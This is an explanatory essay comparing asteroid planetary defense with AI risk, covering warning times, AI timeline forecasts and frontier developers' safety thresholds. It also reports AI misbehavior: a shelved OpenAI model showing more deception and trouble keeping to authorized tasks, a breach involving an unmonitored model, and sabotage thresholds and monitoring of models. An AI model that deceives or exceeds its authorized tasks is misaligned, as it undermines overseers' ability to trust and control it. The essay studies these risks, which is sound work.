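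The outcome also cannot show who was right, except in the worst case. If humanity survives AI, someone who estimated a 10 percent risk can say that the other 90 percent happened. The survey adds less than it seems to, because researchers may share the same arguments and blind spots. Their answers may therefore not be independent estimates.

Tegmark's comparison is stronger as a point about precaution. A 10 percent chance of an asteroid impact would justify serious planning, and IAWN would issue a warning at 1 percent. SMPAG could wait when 2024 YR4 had a 3 percent chance of impact because it expected much better measurements within three months. Nobody can promise better measurements of AI risk that soon, so uncertainty is a weaker reason to wait for AI than it was for 2024 YR4. Tegmark also anticipates the objection that AI, unlike an asteroid, is valuable. He agrees that it could be, if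 people can make its goals match theirs, and wants more time for that work.

### Deciding on rough numbers

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI whether or not anyone can calculate the risk, and carrying on as before is one of those decisions. Planetary defense has never had precise numbers for everything either. More than half of the remaining risk that NASA's team estimated in 2003 came from tsunamis. Later work almost eliminated that part of the estimate, but the search for asteroids was still worth its cost.

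Uncertainty about the probability of extinction from AI matters to a decision only if the decision would change within the range of plausible estimates. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80,000 trillion. A safety measure that cost $10 billion and removed a hundredth of the extinction risk from AI would therefore be worth the money if the risk were above 1 in 80,000, and Freitas-Groff's whole range is above that. Suppose instead that stopping AI development would remove the entire risk but cost $100 trillion in lost benefits, a little less than the world produces in a year. Stopping would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 1 in 800. Freitas-Groff's range extends well to either side of that figure, so people who disagree about the probability will disagree about stopping, and no survey can yet settle the argument. The case for the $10 billion measure is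 also uncertain, because someone still has to show that it would remove a hundredth of the risk.

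## How much warning is there in each case?

A rough estimate of a danger does less harm if there is time to improve it and then to act. Astronomers usually have that time for large asteroids, but often not for comets or small objects. People who forecast AI disagree about how much time is left and how much is needed.

### Decades, months or hours

Cataloged asteroids give the longest warning, because analysts can project their orbits decades ahead. At the end of November 2026, ESA added the asteroid 2026 WM3 to its risk list because it might hit Earth in 2045. According to ESA, it reached −3.5 on the Palermo scale, meaning its chance of hitting was about a three-thousandth of the background risk, and that chance was falling before the month ended. The W in its name means it was discovered in the second half of November, so within about two weeks of its discovery, analysts had identified a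 possible impact 19 years away and begun to rule it out.

Small asteroids are usually too faint to see until they are close. In November 2026, three of them, each a few meters wide, passed nearer to Earth than the geostationary satellites, which orbit 36,000 km up. Judging by their names, which date from that month, astronomers had at most a few weeks' notice. In 2008, astronomers found a 4 m asteroid about 20 hours before it exploded over Sudan. An object approaching at 17 km per second travels the distance from the Moon to Earth in about six hours.

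Objects that come from the direction of the Sun may give no warning at all. The Chelyabinsk object came that way in 2013, and nobody noticed it until it entered the atmosphere (Губайловский, *Китай объявил о начале разработки системы раннего предупреждения об астероидной опасности*). Ground telescopes can't see objects in that part of the sky because the atmosphere scatters sunlight. NEO Surveyor will narrow the blind spot, but it won't look closer than 45 degrees to the Sun. In June 2026, Li Mingtao, chief scientist at the Chinese space agency's asteroid warning center, described China's plan for a network of large ground telescopes and a group of spacecraft that would watch the sunward direction. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that the planetary defense system that includes the network is still under feasibility study.

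Li points out that large asteroids are brighter, so astronomers find them earlier, while the small ones they miss do less damage. Warning therefore tends to be longest for the asteroids that would do the most damage. Long-period comets are an exception because they can be kilometers wide and still arrive at short notice. Stokes and colleagues write that astronomers rarely discover one beyond the orbit of Jupiter, and from there it takes only nine months to reach Earth's orbit.

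In 1996 Paul Chodas of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested how much warning astronomers would have had of an impact by either of two real comets. In his calculations, he altered their orbits so that they hit Earth, then worked out how the impact probability would have risen as observations came in. Stokes and colleagues add an estimate for a third comet, Siding Spring, which passed very close to Mars in 2014.

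| Comet | Time from discovery to encounter | Time left when the probability reached 5 percent | Time left when it reached 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyakutake | 2 months | 50 days | 20 days or less |
| Hale–Bopp | about 18 months | 1 year | 3 months or less |
| Siding Spring | 2 years | about 1 year | a few months |

IAWN would have issued its 1 percent warning somewhat earlier in each case. The probabilities rise late because sunlight turns a comet's ice to gas, and the escaping gas pushes the comet off the path set by gravity by an amount nobody can predict well. Large infrared observatories near Jupiter's orbit might find comets sooner, but Stokes and colleagues doubt they would add much warning.

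### Why deflection takes years

Deflecting an asteroid usually means making it arrive early or late. Earth travels around the Sun at about 30 km per second. For an asteroid as fast as 2024 YR4, Earth's gravity enlarges the target to a radius of about 8,500 km, a distance the planet travels in a little under five minutes. So an asteroid heading for the center of the planet will miss if it arrives about five minutes early or late.

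A spacecraft can't delay a large asteroid by five minutes at once, but a small change in speed adds up. A push along the asteroid's direction of travel also changes the length of its orbit, so the asteroid gets further ahead or behind with every lap. Over several laps, the shift in its position is roughly

shift = 3 × change in speed × time

Changing an asteroid's speed by 1 cm per second shifts its position by about 9,500 km over ten years, which is enough to make it miss Earth. With only one year left, the change would have to be about 9 cm per second.

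#### What DART did and what Hera found

NASA's DART mission measured how much a single spacecraft can change an asteroid's orbit. In September 2022 it hit Dimorphos, a 151 m asteroid that circles a larger one called Didymos. Dimorphos had been moving at 17 cm per second, completing a circle with a radius of about 1.2 km every 11 hours 55 minutes. The impact shortened the orbit by about 33 minutes, or 4.6 percent. The percentage change in an orbit's duration is about three times the percentage change in speed, so the speed changed by about 1.5 percent, or 2.7 mm per second.

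If Dimorphos had been orbiting the Sun alone and heading for the center of the Earth, DART's push would have needed 33 years to make it miss. With ten years of warning, deflecting it would have taken four DARTs. An asteroid twice as wide has eight times the mass, so the same spacecraft would change its speed by only an eighth as much.

The result also depends on the asteroid, because debris flying backward from the crater adds to the push. ESA's Hera spacecraft arrived in November 2026 to see what the collision had done. Scientists had thought Dimorphos might have an enormous crater, a new shape or no visible change, and the first images, taken from 25 to 30 km away, showed a combination of all three. A stadium-sized crater had flattened the whole width of one face, which ESA's *Hera’s asteroid shows its crater face* (2026) identifies as the side facing Didymos. Boulder fields elsewhere looked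 the same as in DART's last pictures. Hera will now move closer and release two shoebox-sized probes. The findings could help scientists defend Earth, according to The Planetary Society's *Hera's first close-up images of Didymos and Dimorphos* (2026).

A collision that reshapes one side of a 151 m asteroid might break up a weaker one and leave several pieces on course for Earth, so it makes sense to inspect an asteroid before hitting it. Inspection takes time. Hera spent more than two years travelling to Didymos. DART hit its target a little over five years after NASA moved the mission into preliminary design in June 2017, even though astronomers had known about the asteroid since 1996 and NASA could choose the date. Gentler methods, such as using the gravity of a spacecraft flying alongside to tug the asteroid, need more than a decade's notice, according to Li.

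### Russell's asteroid of 2069

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Stuart Russell responds to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared the fear of superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell writes that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. There would be an emergency project at once, because "we can't say in advance how much time is needed." When to start worrying about a problem therefore depends on how long a solution may take, as well as on how far away the problem is.

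The argument amounts to a simple rule, which is to start no later than the moment when

time left = preparation time + margin

Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid 30 years before impact. Deflecting it takes ten years, with five to build and fly a spacecraft and five for the push to take effect. With no margin, work has to start within 20 years of discovery. If planners want a ten-year margin for a complete second attempt, it has to start within ten.

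This gives the latest safe date, but starting sooner may be better. If work on the same asteroid begins immediately, the push has 25 years to take effect instead of five and can be a fifth as strong, so two spacecraft like DART could do what would otherwise take seven. When the impact is uncertain, waiting also has an advantage, because most possible impacts turn out to be misses. SMPAG's 50-year horizon for mission planning leaves time to wait and still start early.

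Uncertainty about how long preparation will take is a reason to start earlier. If an impact is 30 years away and deflection will probably take ten years but might take 25, anyone who wants to be ready in the bad case has to start within five years. In Russell's example, nobody knows how long the work could take, so the only safe time to start is now. His argument holds as long as starting means research, which costs little compared with the danger. The argument alone isn't enough to determine how much to spend or whether anyone should stop building AI in the meantime.

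### When might dangerous AI arrive?

Astronomers can calculate the date of a possible asteroid impact from the asteroid's orbit. AI forecasters have to choose which event to predict, and many choose the point when AI systems become better than people at AI research, because they expect much faster progress after that. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a superhuman AI researcher as a system that would let a company replace its entire human research staff and do better than the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them now expect it in 2027, unless developers slow down substantially on purpose. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

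Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating from AI company staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the latest evidence on the pace of progress, gives February 2027. The estimates span about 16 months, though they share much of the same evidence.

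AI Futures Project has often changed its forecast dates. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's middle estimate for AI that could replace all of a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. By November, they believed AI had produced a pace of progress to which even their most aggressive model in August had given less than a 4 percent chance. The possible impact date of asteroid 2024 YR4 stayed at 22 December 2032 while the impact probability rose sixtyfold in two months, whereas the forecast date for AI can move by a year or more between updates.

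#### METR's evidence from Anthropic

The biggest reason for the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

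Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that help from AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which matches the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

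Outsiders can't check much of the evidence about AI risk. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. By contrast, astronomers send their asteroid measurements to one public center, and anyone can use them to recompute an orbit.

#### Reasons for doubt

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The lab's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind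 chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements could be true if AI's help has only kept progress on its old trend, or the situation could have changed within weeks.

The difference between the companies may be real, or Anthropic may partly have been catching up. Todd raised the second possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* after an earlier jump in Anthropic's results, and also suggested that the company had made an increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat. METR is confident that faster growth in compute doesn't explain the later speed-up, but catching up is harder to rule out, because METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers.

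Progress can also speed up once without continuing to accelerate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures. The best fit was a straight line followed by a steeper one, and the change apparently came from models trained to reason before they answer. A single speedup would be a weaker reason to expect a runaway process than continuing acceleration. Still, Lifland and colleagues get a date by the end of 2027 even if the recent pace doesn't increase. A skeptic therefore has to argue that the recent pace is an overestimate, or that scores on well-defined tasks are a poor guide to messy research.

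The group's own record partly supports the skeptic. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and later revised this to about 75 percent. People inside the companies are also uncertain. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave at least a 60 percent chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, which leaves up to 40 percent for a later date or never.

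The table applies the rule to a range of dates without adding a margin. The 2036 and 2046 rows represent skeptics' views, and the two preparation times are illustrative.

| Dangerous AI arrives | Latest start if preparation takes 2 years | Latest start if it takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| late 2027 | late 2025 | late 2017 |
| late 2028 | late 2026 | late 2018 |
| late 2036 | late 2034 | late 2026 |
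| late 2046 | late 2044 | late 2036 |

Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2036 has plenty of time if preparation takes two years and none to spare if it takes ten. Only the last row allows a delay in both columns. Preparation time therefore matters as much as the arrival date, but people have studied it far less.

### Why nobody knows how long preparation takes

Engineers can estimate how long an asteroid deflection will take because they know the steps, and orbit analysts can tell whether it worked by measuring the new orbit and checking that it misses Earth. AI safety researchers have no agreed list of steps or test of success, and a method that controls today's models may fail on stronger ones. Engineers can scale DART's result to a heavier asteroid roughly in proportion to its mass, but safety researchers have no such rule for predicting whether a method will work on the next model.

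The existing estimates are far apart, and they are guesses rather than calculations like the one for an asteroid. Dario Amodei has written that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up the safety research.

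AI could shorten the preparation, since it can help with safety research as well as with building stronger models. If it sped up both equally, neither would gain on the other. But some of the preparation is political. At 1.7 times the old pace, 17 months of progress would take ten months, but a treaty that takes three years to negotiate would still take three years.

Some preparation may also be impossible in advance, just as, in LeCun's example, nobody could have made turbojets safe in 1930. This is a fair objection to a plan that tries to finish the safety work early, but it makes the timing harder. If the most useful work can begin only when the systems are nearly dangerous, it has to be finished in the short time before they become dangerous, and faster progress would make that time shorter.

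For asteroids, not knowing how long preparation will take is a reason to start sooner. The same reasoning supports starting AI safety research now. It gives less support to a pause in AI development, because someone also has to decide when the pause can end, and nobody can yet say what would count as being prepared.

### Buying time

AI companies can also gain time to prepare by training their next model later, whereas nobody can postpone an asteroid. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers should slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI self-improvement. A company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research on the next one.

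Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this proposal in the AI Futures Project's model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. By the same proportion, a 90-day wait would delay superintelligence by about six months. All these delays are well short of the year or two that Amodei had hoped for, though they depend on the Project's model, whose predicted dates have moved a good deal this year.

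Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer wholly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that reaching a critical level would take six more generations of models, in which case the waits would total 84 days. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company is also delaying the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. This delay may matter more than the 14-day wait because it postpones the new model itself.

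A waiting period could do more than add time if people learned something during it. SMPAG could wait on asteroid 2024 YR4 because waiting would bring more information. Sixty days of testing might or might not expose a dangerous model, so the proposal needs a rule for what happens if the results are unclear.

Amodei opposes a full pause. He argues that authoritarian states might get ahead, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter than the many years he thinks are needed. They disagree mostly about how much preparation time is needed. A national slowdown might provide a year or two, but only an international one could provide ten.

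### Is a comet the closer comparison?

The warning time for AI is more like that for a long-period comet than for a cataloged asteroid. There is no catalog of future dangerous systems, and the warning may become convincing only when little time is left. Comets are hardest to predict as they approach the Sun and start to give off gas, and AI progress may be hardest to predict once AI does much of the research. In both cases, the defenses that help most are those people build before they know exactly what is coming.

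The comparison is weaker in other respects. A company knows when it starts to train a model and can stop, whereas a comet comes from outside. Smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, can also reveal a problem before a much worse incident, while a comet on its first visit gives no such sign. AI developers therefore have more chances to act than astronomers do, if they watch for the signs and are willing to respond.

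Astronomers left long-period comets, which account for 1 percent of the risk, out of the survey goals, and the danger from them did not change. Stokes and colleagues expected an asteroid survey to give at least months of warning for most threatening comets as a by-product, which is enough time for civil defense but far too little to build a deflection mission.

It was reasonable for the astronomers to set comets aside because comets made up such a small share of the risk. If comets had made up most of it, the short warning would have been a reason to prepare a defense before any particular comet appeared. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is 1 in 1,000 over the next decade puts its yearly chance more than a thousand times above that of a global disaster from an undiscovered asteroid. For that person, the astronomers' reasoning doesn't apply, and late warning and the lack of a catalog are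 reasons to prepare early.

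## What thresholds do AI developers and governments use?

Some AI companies have tried to prepare early by publishing rules that tie stronger safeguards to what their models can do. Like SMPAG's thresholds for asteroids, these rules set out in advance what happens when a threshold is crossed. However, the companies define their thresholds by a model's abilities, without the probability that SMPAG's include.

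### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer says it will apply stronger safeguards. A model might cross one when it can help a person with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the probability of harm of a given severity, such as a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that a model contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people.

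The risk from a model can change a lot while its capabilities stay the same. Suppose 200 people a year try to use a model to make a weapon, its safeguards stop 99 percent of them, and 1 in 100 of the rest succeeds. The chance of an attack is then about 200 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 2 percent a year. If the safeguards stop only 90 percent, the chance rises to about 18 percent.

Testers can find out whether a model gives useful help with a weapon, but they can't measure how many people will try to make one or how many will get past the safeguards. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) find that companies do not seem to use risk thresholds and instead use capability thresholds, which set limits by what models can do. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend choosing a risk threshold first, using it to help set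 the capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. In the example, a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would allow the safeguards to let through only 1 attempt in 20,000. Without that limit, nobody could tell whether stopping 99 percent of attempts was good enough.

A capability threshold is therefore closer to SMPAG's size limits than to its probability thresholds, because an asteroid's size indicates how much damage it could do but not how likely it is to hit Earth.

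### The companies' own rules

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of a dozen developers. Most of them set capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the most detailed policies.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make weapons of catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind. Another threshold covers AI systems with enough access and responsibility that they could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely through sabotage.

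The most precise threshold concerns automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal pace and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. The normal pace is the fastest that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. If improvements in hardware and algorithms multiply effective computing power by 9 in a normal year, they would multiply it by 81 in a year at double pace.

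For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own planned safeguards next to the stricter ones it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It promises to work toward the stricter safeguards but does not commit to meeting them alone. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report that estimates the risk left after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision.

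#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. The company designed it to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI has committed to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards.

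OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is much higher than Anthropic's for automated research. A model reaches it by outperforming human research scientists, or by cutting the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

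#### Google DeepMind

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers DeepMind's models, calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 the company added lower thresholds, Tracked Capability Levels, for less severe risks. Google also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to show when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. These are the most similar to the asteroid system because they create a margin in which to act. If a model reaches an alert threshold but turns out to be far from the critical level, Google may move the threshold.

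Under the framework, a model poses an acceptable risk if it has reached none of the levels, or if Google judges that its safeguards have brought the remaining risk "to an acceptable level". The second condition is circular, and Google admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

None of the three companies states a probability of catastrophe that it would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave a framework built on Critical Capability Levels a score of 0 percent for expressing its risk tolerance in numbers, because the framework mentioned only "severe harm" without defining it. OpenAI defines the term but gives no accompanying probability. By contrast, the US working group on asteroids paired its figure of about 100 American deaths with a 10 percent chance of impact.

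#### Comparing risk with rivals

All three companies allow arguments based on marginal risk, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as the difference between a model's risk and some chosen baseline. Google reasons that if other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously promised not to release anything above "medium" risk. When such an argument plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

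The argument has some merit, since withholding a model protects nobody if criminals can use an equally capable one. But it lets the total risk grow. Suppose each company accepts any model that is at most 10 percent riskier than the riskiest one already available. After ten releases at that limit, the riskiest model would be about 2.6 times as risky as at the start, even though every company had followed its rule.

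### How the thresholds worked in 2026

#### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made stronger commitments until February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. The original 2023 version also committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

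Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. It argues that the total danger depends on every developer, and that if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company now promises to delay its models in only two cases, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in others. The first is if it has a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is if it has strong evidence that all competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can show that they have contained the risk. In that case, the delay would last until Anthropic's own precautions matched theirs.

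The reasoning is coherent, and models of an AI race show the same problem of competition. But a promise that depends on rivals is of little use when they are reckless or secretive, because Anthropic would then have no such evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility.

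The rewrite came as the old threshold was becoming hard to apply. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but wrote that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and involved more subjective judgment than it liked. The timing shows the weakness of letting a company revise its own limit while one of its models is close to it, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the rules because a model was about to break them. Anthropic has issued four further versions since then, two of which changed the definition of the research threshold.

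Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer in computing power between the models it tested and the next threshold, as a safety margin. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because its tests could not support so precise a prediction. This was honest, but it left outsiders unable to tell how much warning the tests would give.

#### Anthropic's research threshold

In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the research threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy allows this because either observing or expecting a doubling is enough to meet the threshold. Acting on an expectation is sensible when the aim is to prepare early, and astronomers likewise issue warnings years before a possible impact. But Anthropic's expectation depends largely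 on evidence that outsiders can't see.

Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR judged that the report understated the acceleration. The outside check was useful, but it was possible only because Anthropic gave METR access to its data.

Under the policy, once a model meets this threshold, an outside reviewer must assess any risk report that covers it and leaves out important information. Meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige the company to slow down. The same evidence would not have met OpenAI's threshold, because a doubling is far short of the fivefold speed-up in its framework. Setting one threshold for everyone would require choosing between these two very different lines.

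#### OpenAI and Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI treated a model as having reached a Critical threshold for the first time. It announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that a coming model, Astra, had done well enough in tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI acted before it was sure the model had crossed the threshold, much as IAWN issues a warning when the chance of an asteroid impact reaches 1 percent.

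OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described wider measures, taken partly in response to the attack on Hugging Face. The company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned training run. Automated monitors now inspected the models' internal activity at every step. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false, they were to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

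The attack exposed a gap in the rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. An action threshold helps only if someone is measuring the risk. The orbit centers began calculating 2024 YR4's chance of impact within days of its discovery, without first deciding that it looked dangerous.

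On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, the first to do so, and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. The Critical rating therefore changed the conditions of release but did not prevent it. The UK AI Security Institute later checked the rating independently. Its report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), found that both models broke into the institute's most difficult simulated network in every completed run. The institute regarded this as support for OpenAI's rating.

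OpenAI did hold back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed a different kind of test. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reports that the company dropped the model's planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards for alignment, meaning it did not reliably behave as its developers intended. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble keeping to authorized tasks. The capability thresholds would not have caught this, because a model can become less trustworthy without becoming more capable. The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a release for safety, but nobody outside OpenAI could have predicted it from a published number.

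OpenAI plans to revise its *Preparedness Framework*. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue training any leading model. OpenAI would like these to become safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments used in other dangerous industries, but doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The company's later *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers of protection, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release.

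### What laws and codes require

Governments have so far told developers to have rules and publish them, and have left the acceptable level of risk to the companies.

The European Union has gone furthest in asking developers to address acceptable risk. The safety chapter of its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks developers to define tiers of risk, add safety margins and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable before they proceed. Developers define the tiers mainly by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. The code does not state how much risk is acceptable.

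California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU code. The framework covers risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI commits to estimating probability as well as severity for most kinds of risk, and to not releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it decides by "holistic judgment" and states no limit.

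New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's yearly revenue. SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

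The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, has the nearest deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

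Auditors usually compare a company's conduct with a standard. If that standard is the company's own framework, they can confirm that the company ran its tests and applied its safeguards, but not that the remaining risk is small enough. METR (2025) drew up a sample framework based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, and states that it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could therefore follow such a framework in full and still expose the public to a risk that METR itself considers too high.

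### Proposals for numerical limits

Koessler and colleagues mostly discuss how to choose and use a risk limit, and they regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to set one. Among those who have named a figure for AI, Russell suggested about 1 in 100 million a year for extinction, and Price used the accident rate of commercial flights as a crude upper bound.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* contrasts AI with the UK nuclear industry, where the regulator treats a yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Limits on AI risk could have the same structure.

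The table applies those two limits to estimates of extinction risk from AI, with each estimate spread evenly over the years it covers. Freitas-Groff's estimates cover the 44 years to 2070.

| Estimate of the risk from AI | Per year | Compared with the UK ceiling (1 in 10,000) | Compared with the UK floor (1 in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas-Groff's lowest, 1 in 10,000 by 2070 | about 2 in a million | about 44 times below | about 2 times above |
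| 1 in 1,000 over a decade | 1 in 10,000 | equal to it | 100 times above |
| Freitas-Groff's highest, 1 in 6 by 2070 | about 4 in 1,000 | about 38 times above | about 3,800 times above |
| 10 percent over a decade | 1 in 100 | 100 times above | 10,000 times above |

Even the lowest estimate is above the level the nuclear regulator considers broadly acceptable. If that estimate is right, these rules would not require AI development to stop, but developers would still have to show that they had done everything reasonable to make it safer.

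The comparison makes AI risk look more acceptable than it should in one respect. The UK limits, like the nuclear waste rule that Kent used, protect the individuals most exposed. If a plant exposed 10,000 neighbors to the maximum risk allowed, the expected toll would be one death a year, while an extinction risk at the same limit would have an expected toll of 800,000.

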